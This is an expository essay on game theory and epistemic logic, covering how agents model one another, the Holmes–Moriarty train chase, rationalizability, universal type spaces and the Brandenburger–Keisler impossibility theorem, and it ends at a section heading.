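# Modelling other agents as bounded reasoners, and whether mutual rationality is logically consistent

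## What does it mean for one agent to model another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. Chess is the standard example, but elections, wage bargaining and arms races have the same structure. To choose well in such a situation, an agent has to predict the others using a model, which is a description of them from which it can work out what they will probably do. A forecaster models the weather in the same sense, but other agents, unlike the weather, are usually trying to predict the agent that is predicting them.

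According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory treats whatever the agent does not control as a move of nature, while game theory treats it as the product of someone else's deliberation, which takes the agent's own deliberation into account. Most of game theory also assumes that the agents are rational and believe each other to be rational. Whether they can all be right about each other at once is not obvious, and depends partly on what form their models of each other take.

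### Games, best replies and equilibrium

Formally, a game consists of players, each with a set of strategies and a utility function. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player does at every point where she might have to choose. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. The numbers can reflect guilt or the pleasure of winning as well as money. Because they measure only one player's preferences, one player's 3 can't be meaningfully compared with another's 2.

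The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or defect by testifying. In the table, Row picks the row, Col picks the column, and the first number in each cell is Row's utility.

| | Col cooperates | Col defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

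A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against given strategies of the others. If Col cooperates, Row's best reply is to defect, which gets her 3 instead of 2. If Col defects, her best reply is still to defect, which gets her 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Col, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Row does not need a model of Col to work this out, because her best reply is the same whatever he does.

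In matching pennies, a player badly needs a model of her opponent. Each player lays down a coin, heads or tails up. Row wins if the coins match, and Col wins if they differ.

| | Col lays heads | Col lays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row lays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row lays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, no cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would have won by showing the other side of the coin. The game does have an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

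Suppose Col lays heads with probability q. Row's expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if she lays heads, and 1 − 2q if she lays tails. If q is above 1/2, she does best to lay heads every time, but then Col would do better to lay tails. If q is below 1/2, she does best to lay tails every time, but then Col would do better to lay heads. Row is indifferent between heads and tails only when q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, Col is indifferent only when Row lays heads with probability 1/2, so in equilibrium both lay heads with probability 1/2 and each has an expected utility of 0. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

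If each player expects the others to play their parts in an equilibrium, and they do, then every expectation is correct and nobody has a reason to act differently. This doesn't prove that rational agents can model each other correctly, because it doesn't explain how they form their expectations. Suppose two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each can either carry on with a deer hunt, which needs both of them, or settle for a hare. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt deer, and also for both to take hares. If one hunter expects her partner to go for the deer, while he expects her to go for a hare, she will go for the deer and he will go for a hare. Each makes the best reply to what they expect, but both expectations are wrong.

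### Two ways to describe an opponent

So far the players have appeared only as utility functions. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) describes a "rational man" who asks what is feasible, what is desirable, and which feasible option is the most desirable. This procedure rests on strong assumptions: the agent knows all his options, can rank them all, calculates without error, and chooses the same way however the choice is worded. In a game he also needs beliefs about the other players. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", to which one attaches degrees of belief as one would to chance events. A full description of an opponent is then a utility function, a set of beliefs, and the assumption that he maximises expected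 utility.

Economists who use this description need not believe that anyone calculates. Rubinstein gives the example of a consumer whose rule of thumb is to spend a fixed share α of her income on one good and the rest on another. She behaves exactly as if she were maximising the utility function x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts she buys.

One can also describe the rule of thumb itself. A program is a finite set of instructions that a computer could follow; here, one that takes in what an agent observes and picks the agent's action. Consider an opponent, Col, who plays matching pennies over and over by this program:

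1. In the first round, lay heads.
2. In every later round, look up Row's last coin and lay the other side.

Described as a maximiser, Col has a utility of 1 when the coins differ and −1 when they match. He believes with probability 0.7 that Row will lay tails in the first round, and with the same probability that she will repeat her last coin in each later round. Laying the opposite of the coin he expects gives him an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and matching it gives −0.4, so he lays the opposite. As long as his beliefs do not change, the two descriptions predict the same coin in every round.

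The maximiser and the program behave differently when Row's play or the payoffs change. Row can beat this opponent every time by starting with heads and then alternating. A maximiser ought to notice after a while that she never plays the same side twice in a row, revise his belief and play differently. The program keeps losing, because it contains no instruction for that case. If a win with tails suddenly paid Col ten times as much, the maximiser, with the beliefs above, would play tails in every round, and the program would run as before.

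AI researchers now infer programs of this sort from behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that writes short programs to reproduce what an observed agent does. In one of these programs, for a task with blocks, the agent starts in an idle state and switches to picking up when it stands on a block and carries nothing. *RevengeBench* (2026) sets the harder task of recovering a rival's policy as working code when the only way to probe the rival is to play against it. It then tests whether the recovered code improves later play.

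A reliable model of this kind can turn a game into an ordinary decision problem for one agent. As *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) points out, an agent that knows for sure how its opponents will act can treat them as part of the environment. If it is unsure, it can assign probabilities to a set of policies they might follow. Row's alternating coins solve a single-agent problem, and an easy one, because Col's program responds to nothing about her except her last coin.

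Rubinstein's own example is harder. Two players want to choose the same action, but each has a different favourite. Knowing Col's utilities does not tell Row much. She should give way if he insists on his favourite against everybody, but if he insists only against players he thinks are weak, she has to know what he thinks of her. So a full model of Col has to cover his responses to every type of opponent, including opponents who respond to him. Rubinstein observes that these responses cannot be arbitrary, because there are always more ways of responding to the members of a set than there are members, so no set of types could include every possible response to itself. He therefore models an opponent as an algorithm that receives a finite description of the other player's algorithm and outputs an action.

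### Programs, the halting problem and the diagonal argument

Turing (1936) defined the notion of a program exactly in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Mathematicians have since proposed many other definitions of computation, and Rubinstein notes that all of them have turned out to be equivalent.

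Two of Turing's results matter for agents that model each other. He showed how to encode any machine's instructions as a whole number, so that one machine can take another's instructions as input. For example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately gets a 47-digit number. He also described a universal machine, which can read any other machine's instructions and compute whatever that machine computes.

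A program can therefore simulate any opponent that is also a program. But the simulation may never finish, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will. The problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input is called the halting problem. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof that no program solves it. Suppose a program H did solve it. We could then build a program Q that takes any program P as input and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text. Q loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. Given its own text, Q would therefore halt if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

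Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the term nor the proof in his 1936 paper, where he proved closely related theorems about machines he designed to run for ever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the term in 1958. Anyone who runs a program for long enough can tell if it has halted or fallen into a repeating loop, but there is no general way to recognise a program that will run for ever without repeating itself.

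The proof is a diagonal argument, which rules out a universal predictor by constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever is predicted. The argument uses a table that lists every program down the side and the same programs, in the same order, along the top. Each cell records what the program on the left does when it is given the text of the program above, so the diagonal records what each program does when it is given its own text. Reversing every diagonal entry produces a list that differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on, so no program in the table behaves that way. But if some program could compute all the diagonal entries, adding one instruction to reverse them would produce a program that belongs in the table. Therefore no program can compute them all.

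This argument doesn't depend on halting and applies equally to programs that choose heads or tails. In matching pennies, Col wins by doing the opposite of what Row predicts. If Row's program could always predict Col's coin and match it, and Col's program could always predict Row's coin and play the other side, their coins would have to be both the same and different.

The argument requires that the contrary program can run the predictor, so it does not apply to a predictor more powerful than everything it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a theoretical example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment (one whose behaviour can be worked out by a program that always finishes) and does reasonably well in all of them, but it is not itself computable, so it is not among the things it can model. The paper contrasts AIXI with an agent that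 is part of the world it acts in. Such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Two equally powerful players cannot both have AIXI's advantage over each other.

### Bounded rationality

These limits hold even for a computer with unlimited time. Real agents face much tighter limits, and the economist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice around them. His 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a model for "organisms of limited computational ability". The version published under the same title in 1955 set the task of replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* traces the term "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1957 book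 *Models of Man*. The term means choice by an agent whose time, memory or reasoning is limited, so that the agent may miss the best reply. Simon's later dictionary entry, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), also mentions limits of knowledge.

In one of Simon's examples of such choice, a man selling his house settles on an acceptable price of $15,000, which Simon calls an aspiration level. He can then judge each offer by whether it reaches that price, without ranking all possible prices. Chess players do something similar. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight on each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the lines to examine in two middle-game positions to fewer than 100.

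Besides lacking facts, an agent may not have worked out everything that follows from the facts it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so the standard theory of rational belief requires her to get it right, even if computing it would cost more than the prize.

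Simon thought games raised a deeper difficulty. In a letter of December 1996, which Rubinstein prints in his book, he recalled concluding from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding work on game theory that the concept of rationality became "irremediably ill-defined" once players could try to outguess one another.

### Four questions about mutual rationality

Simon's complaint covers several different problems. The question of whether mutual rationality is consistent can mean at least four things, and answering one does not settle the others.

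Row has beliefs about what Col will do, about what he believes about her, and about what he believes she believes. Players have common belief in rationality when everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. We need mathematics to show that beliefs of unlimited depth can be consistent. Matching pennies is an encouraging case, because each player can correctly expect the other to toss a fair coin.

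A best reply may exist even though no program can compute it in every case. There may be nothing wrong with Row's beliefs, and she may even have the full text of Col's program, but she may still lack a procedure that uses that text to choose a best reply and always finishes.

Can players learn to predict each other? Real players aren't given matching beliefs, so they start with guesses and revise them as they watch each other play. But while Row is learning Col's habits, Col is changing them in response to what he has learned about hers.

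When players move in turn, Row may see Col make a move that she thinks no rational player would make. She has to decide whether he slipped, was never rational, or wants her to think he is irrational, and her next move depends on the answer. Her assumption before the game that he was rational does not tell her which explanation is right.

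## Does reasoning about an equal opponent go on forever?

Before Oskar Morgenstern and von Neumann wrote the book that gave Simon his doubts, Morgenstern had argued that two people who try to outguess each other cannot both have perfect foresight. He was criticizing a theory of markets. Economists in the 1930s were studying economies in which everybody's plans for the future fit together. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) explains that for plans to fit together, people must correctly foresee the prices their plans depend on. But prices depend on what other people do, and those people are forecasting too. Morgenstern made his objection in a 1935 article, *Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium*, and illustrated it with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

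Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent and escape Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. As the train pulls out, Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform and realises Moriarty can hire a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and Holmes dies if they choose the same one.

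In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Morgenstern argued that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. A cleverer Holmes would then have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, a still cleverer Moriarty would have followed him there, and so on. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not further thinking, could end the chain.

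He was right if foresight means knowing for certain which station the other man will choose. The two men can't both predict each other's choice correctly and act on that prediction, just as two players can't in matching pennies. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern let the two men predict probabilities instead.

### The odds on Holmes

Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, so Holmes's utilities are Moriarty's with the opposite sign.

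| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes leaves at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 for killing Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover and escapes. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Moriarty gets 0, because Holmes is alive but still in England.

Let p be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Moriarty's expected utility is 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p if Holmes leaves at Canterbury. Holmes wants to minimise this utility. In equilibrium, as with the coins, each man's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. Holmes is indifferent only when 150p − 50 = 100 − 100p, so p = 0.6.

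Let q be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's expected utility is 100q if he goes to Dover and −50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 150q if he stops at Canterbury. These are equal when q = 0.4. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time, and Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time. They meet at Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so Holmes has a 48% chance of being killed. He has a 16% chance of escaping to the Continent and a 36% chance of slipping away at Canterbury. Moriarty's expected utility is 40.

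Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as" 48% dead when his train leaves London. Carter objects that 48% is only his chance of dying as judged before the journey, and that he will end it either dead or alive. The phrase may have been a joke, but the same footnote recalls that Morgenstern's 1928 book on economic forecasting suggested the trip was unnecessary, because the two men could work out the loser beforehand. In the equilibrium they can't do this, however clever they are, because the result depends on two random choices. Holmes would therefore be foolish to surrender before the journey.

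### Best replies, beliefs and simulations

Morgenstern's story runs together three chains of reasoning that could each go on for ever.

A chain of best replies starts with some action, followed by the best reply to it, the best reply to that reply, and so on. In the train chase, the chain repeats the same four steps. If Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes should leave at Canterbury. Moriarty should then stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should go on to Dover, and so Moriarty should go to Dover. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chain settles on mutual defection at once. The chain therefore prevents a decision only in some games, and only for a player who insists on following it until it ends.

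Beliefs about beliefs have no end in any game, but this is harmless, because nobody has to work through the levels one at a time. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, describe such beliefs with a list of possible types of each player. Each type has an action, a utility function and a set of probabilities for the other player's types. For the train chase, four types are enough:

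- Holmes has a Dover type and a Canterbury type. Both think that Moriarty is his Dover type with probability 0.6.
- Moriarty has a Dover type and a Canterbury type. Both think that Holmes is his Dover type with probability 0.4.

We can find what Holmes believes about Moriarty's beliefs by looking up the types of Moriarty that Holmes thinks possible and reading off their probabilities. We can repeat this indefinitely, so two lines of text fix the beliefs at every depth. (Whether one model could contain every belief that players might hold is a harder question.) Every type also chooses a best reply to its beliefs, so Holmes and Moriarty have common belief in rationality.

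Simulation is different because it takes time. Suppose Holmes predicts Moriarty by simulating his reasoning. If Moriarty reasons the same way, Holmes has to simulate Moriarty's simulation of Holmes, which contains a simulation of Moriarty, and so on. Each simulation has to finish before the one that contains it can continue, so none of them ever finishes and Holmes never reaches a decision.

People who predict others by simulation must therefore stop somewhere. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) gives an example based on the deer hunt. Two hunters who both go for the deer get $3 each. If they both take hares, they get $1 each. If only one takes hares, that hunter gets $2 and the other gets nothing. One hunter imagines herself in her partner's place and supposes that he expects her to go for the deer. She concludes that he will go for the deer, so she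 does too. Her simulation ends because she has assumed her partner's belief without simulating how he reached it. If she had assumed that he expected her to take hares, she would have taken hares. Her prediction can be wrong if he reasons differently, for example if he always picks the action with the best worst case, which here is taking hares.

### What the equilibrium leaves unexplained

The equilibrium ends the chain of best replies because it is a fixed point, an input that a rule returns unchanged. The rule here takes a strategy for each player and gives the best replies to them. If we put in the 60–40 strategies of Holmes and Moriarty, the same strategies are among the best replies. We found them by solving two equations, without following the chain. If somebody announced these probabilities to both men, neither would have a reason to change his plans, so Morgenstern's paradox doesn't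 apply to predictions of this kind.

If Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time, Holmes's expected utility is −40 whichever station he chooses, so he would do just as well by always going to Dover as by mixing his choices as the equilibrium requires. We calculated Holmes's probability of 40% by making Moriarty indifferent, a technique that Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls the payoff-equating method. This method doesn't give Holmes a reason to choose that probability.

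In a zero-sum game there is a partial answer, because the equilibrium strategy limits Holmes's expected loss to 40 whatever Moriarty does. If Holmes instead always leaves at Canterbury, he loses 100 when Moriarty guesses it. This limit matters to Holmes if he fears Moriarty can predict him, but not if he is already sure that Moriarty will mix 60–40. In games that are not zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy may give no such protection.

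Aumann and Brandenburger avoid the problem by supposing that nobody randomises. Holmes picks a station, and the 60% describes Moriarty's uncertainty about which one. We then don't have to explain why Holmes would toss a coin, but we do have to explain why Moriarty is exactly 60% sure. Nash suggested another interpretation in his 1950 thesis, quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*. Each role has a large population of players, who meet at random and learn from experience which actions do well. The probabilities are then the proportions of each population that choose each action, and the players need not reason about each other.

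Many games also have several equilibria. In the deer hunt, a hunter who thinks her partner will go for the deer with probability p expects $3p from the deer and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p dollars from hares. She should go for the deer if p is above 1/2, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine p. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people settle on focal points, solutions that stand out because of something the table omits, such as the names of the strategies or the players' shared past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream game theory has never built focal points into its formal structure, and there is little systematic work on them because they depend on the players' culture and background. The hunters might also talk beforehand and agree on the deer, which is better for both. It is unclear whether talking helps in other games if nobody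 has to keep the agreement.

### What rationality alone implies

Equilibrium requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with each other. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out what follows if we drop that requirement and assume only common belief in rationality. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. That belief may include only strategies that are themselves best replies to some belief of the same kind, and so on without end.

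In a small game we can find the rationalizable strategies by crossing out the others.

| | Col plays left | Col plays middle | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

1. Col gets more from middle than from right whatever Row does, so if he is rational he won't play right.
2. Row would play bottom only if she thought right was likely enough. If she believes that Col is rational, she plays top.
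3. If Col believes that Row is rational and that she believes he is, he expects top and plays middle.

Only top and middle are left, and each is the best reply to the other.

In a game with finitely many strategies, crossing out never removes every strategy. Whatever a player believes about the other's remaining strategies, at least one of her own is a best reply, and that one stays. The process also stops, because there are only finitely many strategies to remove. Each remaining strategy is then a best reply to some belief about the other player's remaining strategies. We can therefore create a type for each remaining strategy and give it that belief. Every type is rational and thinks only rational types possible, which proves that common belief in rationality is consistent in every finite game where the players move once and at the same time. It can fail in games with infinitely many strategies.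 For example, a player whose utility is the whole number she names has no best reply, because she could always name a larger one.

Consistent beliefs need not be correct, though. In the train chase, all the strategies are rationalizable. Holmes can leave at Canterbury because he expects Moriarty to go to Dover. He can expect that because he thinks Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, as Holmes would if he expected Moriarty to stop at Canterbury. Moriarty would stop there if he expected Holmes to leave there, so the chain of best replies returns to its start. Both men can therefore be perfectly rational whichever station they choose, but if each is certain of the other's station, at least one of them is wrong.

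### When beliefs form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both know the utility functions, both know that they are both rational, and each knows what the other believes about his action. Here, "know" means "assign probability 1 to".

To see why, suppose Moriarty thinks Holmes might leave at Canterbury. Moriarty knows what Holmes wants, what Holmes expects of him, and that Holmes is rational, so leaving at Canterbury must be a best reply to what Holmes expects. The same goes for every action either man thinks the other might take. So if we treat Moriarty's beliefs about Holmes as a mixed strategy for Holmes, and Holmes's beliefs about Moriarty as one for Moriarty, each is a best reply to the other. The proof uses no endless hierarchy of beliefs. This was a surprise because many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger,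 had written that equilibrium depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

With three or more players, the conditions for equilibrium are stronger. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players play matching pennies while a third, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the game's only equilibrium, both coins are fair and independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But suppose Matt believes that each coin is fair but that they will match three times out of four. The bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational, and the game, their rationality and their beliefs can all be common knowledge, yet they are not in equilibrium.

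To rule out such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior, which means the players assign different probabilities only because they have different information. If the players have a common prior, know each other's utility functions and rationality, and have common knowledge of what each believes about all the others' actions, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. Players can also reach an equilibrium by accident without knowing any of this.

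The weak point is the assumption that players know each other's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who has seen the statistics that the salesman uses to predict his customers, but they don't want to overstate its importance. If a player already knows what her opponent expects, what he wants and that he is rational, she needs little further reasoning to predict what he will do.

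### Where should beliefs about an opponent come from?

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey criticised the search for "solution concepts" such as equilibrium. They thought a player should use any evidence she has to form her own probabilities for the others' moves, then maximise her expected utility given those probabilities. In their view, no principle of rationality determines what the probabilities should be. As the philosopher Isaac Levi described their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), whether an opponent is rational is an empirical question, and so is whether he thinks that she is. Kadane and Larkey suggested looking to cognitive psychology for the answers.

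John Harsanyi, a game theorist, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought that game theory should determine which probabilities it is rational to have. He added that its solutions can help a player form reasonable expectations even when opponents are not fully rational.

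The game with three columns supports Harsanyi's view. If Row ignores Col's utilities and treats his three strategies as equally likely, she expects 5/3 from top and 2 from bottom, so she plays bottom. If Col plays middle, she gets 1, whereas top would have given her 3.

The train chase is a harder case for Harsanyi. Suppose Holmes learns that Moriarty went straight to Dover in nine of ten earlier chases. If Holmes takes 0.9 as the probability that Moriarty will do so again, his expected loss from leaving the train at Canterbury is 10, compared with 40 in the equilibrium. Harsanyi could answer that Moriarty knows his own record and may stop at Canterbury this time. But Holmes could foresee that too, and rationality doesn't determine where the guessing stops. To get back to 60%, Harsanyi has to assume that the two men's beliefs are in equilibrium, which is more than assuming that they are rational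 and expect each other to be.

Aumann later tried to build the players' expectation of each other's rationality into their starting beliefs by combining common belief in rationality with a common prior. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that theorists construct these starting beliefs from an equilibrium they have already found. A player who is still deciding can't use them, because she would have to know her choice before she could work out the beliefs meant to justify it.

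## Can one model contain every belief players might hold about each other?

Four types were enough to describe one set of beliefs that Holmes and Moriarty might hold, but the two men might hold many others. A theorist who uses only those four types assumes these other beliefs are impossible. A model that leaves no belief out would be safer. Whether such a model exists depends on what we mean by a belief and on which statements about each other the players must be able to believe.

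### How a type encodes an endless hierarchy

In some games, players are unsure of each other's utilities, options or information. Each player then has a belief hierarchy, which consists of her beliefs about the game, about the others' beliefs, about their beliefs about beliefs, and so on. According to *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, describing these hierarchies level by level held up the analysis of such games for a long time. In 1967, John Harsanyi instead summarised everything relevant about a player in a single type, which she knows but the other players usually don't.

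Suppose Ann and Bob are playing poker. Bob has two types, because his hand is strong or weak and only he has seen it. Ann also has two types, because she may or may not have noticed him smile at his cards, and he doesn't know whether she did.

| Type | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| Ann, who saw a smile | Bob's hand is strong with probability 0.8 |
| Ann, who saw no smile | Bob's hand is strong with probability 0.5 |
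| Bob, with a strong hand | Ann saw a smile with probability 0.5 |
| Bob, with a weak hand | Ann saw a smile with probability 0.2 |

If Ann saw a smile, her first-order belief is that Bob's hand is strong with probability 0.8. A Bob with a strong hand thinks it is a toss-up whether she saw him smile, and a Bob with a weak hand thinks she probably didn't. So Ann believes with probability 0.8 that Bob thinks it is a toss-up, and with probability 0.2 that he thinks she probably didn't see a smile. As with Holmes and Moriarty, we can keep looking up types for as many levels as we like. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, notes that Harsanyi saw the strength of his method in how easily it represents beliefs about beliefs.

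The table has no type of Ann who is certain that Bob's hand is strong. We could add one, but Bob might then hold various beliefs about how likely that type is. Each of these beliefs would need a new type of Bob, and Ann might in turn hold various beliefs about those types.

### When beliefs are probabilities

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that one model can contain every belief players might hold about each other. They started with a set S of possible facts about the game, such as whether Bob's hand is strong or weak. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over S. A second-order belief is a distribution over combinations of a fact in S and the other player's first-order belief. Each further level adds the other player's belief from the level below to these combinations.

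The levels have to be coherent. If Ann's first-order belief gives a strong hand a probability of 0.8, her second-order belief must also give it a total probability of 0.8. She must be certain of her own beliefs, and certain that Bob's hierarchy is coherent, that he is certain hers is coherent, and so on.

The coherent hierarchies form a set T, called the universal type space. For two players it satisfies

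T = Δ(S × T),

where Δ means "all probability distributions over", and the equals sign means that the two sides match one to one. Each type is a distribution over the facts and the other player's types, and every such distribution is a type.

A model can have enough types to cover every belief, because beliefs are probability distributions and there need not be more distributions over types than types. This is possible even though there are always more sets of types than types, much as in Rubinstein's argument about types. For example, the probabilities of all the intervals with fractions as endpoints determine a distribution over a line. We can list those intervals one after another, so a line has only as many distributions as points.

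Mertens and Zamir assumed that S is compact, which roughly means that its points can't go off to infinity or approach a point that is missing. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved a similar theorem in 1993 for complete separable metric spaces, which include the whole number line. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015) explains that Brandenburger and Dekel needed this condition to apply Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which combines an endless series of coherent levels into one distribution. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) constructs a similar space for large populations, in which players have beliefs about how beliefs are distributed across the population.

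The universal space is too large to use directly. Even if S has only two members, T is infinite, and *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes the space as the right answer in general but "useless for computation". However, Mertens and Zamir proved that finite models can approximate any self-contained part of it as closely as we like.

### When beliefs are knowledge

Game theorists often describe what players know without using probabilities. In these models, called knowledge spaces, Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into groups that she can't tell apart, and she knows something if it is true in every state of the group she is in. A knowledge space would be universal if we could map every other one into it while preserving the facts and everyone's knowledge. Heifetz and Samet proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998) that no such space exists if there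 are at least two players and two possible facts.

The difference arises after all the finite levels. Suppose Ann knows that somebody has picked a whole number, but she knows no upper limit for it. She knows that the number is at most *some* n, but there is no particular n for which she knows this. The probability she gives to "at most n", however, must approach 1 as n grows. Heifetz and Samet call this property continuity. Because of it, a player's probabilities for everything at the finite levels also determine her probabilities for whatever depends on all those levels together, whereas her knowledge at the finite levels doesn't determine what she knows about such things.

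Heifetz and Samet illustrated this with two alcoholics and a coin. A player who is sober at level 0 knows how the coin landed, a player who is sober at level 1 knows whether the other was sober at level 0, and so on through the finite levels. Both players eventually give up and stay drunk, so neither can work out when the other gave up. At the first level after all the finite ones, a sober player learns whether the other gave up at an even or an odd level, and he could not have worked this out from what he knew at the finite levels.

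The levels continue beyond that one. The rank of a knowledge space is the first level after which higher levels add no new distinctions. Heifetz and Samet showed that knowledge-preserving maps never lead to a space of lower rank, and constructed spaces of every rank. Any candidate for a universal space therefore leaves out some space of higher rank.

Continuity guarantees that a universal space exists, but it isn't always necessary. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* drops continuity and finds that whether a universal space exists then depends on which events must have probabilities.

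### A belief that Ann cannot hold

Brandenburger and Keisler found a different obstacle in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006). Their models describe beliefs without probabilities. Each player has a set of states, and in each state the player considers some of the other player's states possible. We write Pᵃ(x, y) if Ann in state x considers state y of Bob possible, and Pᵇ(y, x) if Bob in state y considers state x of Ann possible.

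- Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of Bob that she considers possible.
- Ann *assumes* a statement about Bob if the states in which it is true are exactly the states she considers possible.

An assumption is therefore a player's strongest belief about the other player, and all her other beliefs about him follow from it. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will lay heads and that he expects her to lay tails. She believes that he will lay heads, but she doesn't assume it, because he would also lay heads in some states she has ruled out.

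Brandenburger and Keisler showed that this sentence can never be true:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Bob can make this assumption without contradiction. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, suggest imagining that he thinks Ann is a contrarian who rejects whatever he believes. A contradiction arises when Ann believes that he assumes this. If she thinks his assumption is wrong, then he is right about her, so she should think it is right. If she doesn't think his assumption is wrong, then he is mistaken about her, so she should think it is wrong.

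The formal version replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a diagonal formula:

D(x): for every y, if Pᵃ(x, y), then not Pᵇ(y, x).

D is true in a state of Ann exactly when every Bob she considers possible there has ruled out that state. Now suppose that in state x₀, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then every Bob she considers possible in x₀ considers possible exactly the states of Ann in which D is true.

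1. If D(x₀) is true, take any Bob that Ann considers possible. He assumes D, so he considers x₀ possible. But D(x₀) requires that he has ruled it out.
2. If D(x₀) is false, Ann considers some Bob possible who considers x₀ possible. He assumes D, so he considers only states in which D is true possible. So D(x₀) is true after all.

Since both cases lead to a contradiction, Ann has no such state.

### Every model has a hole

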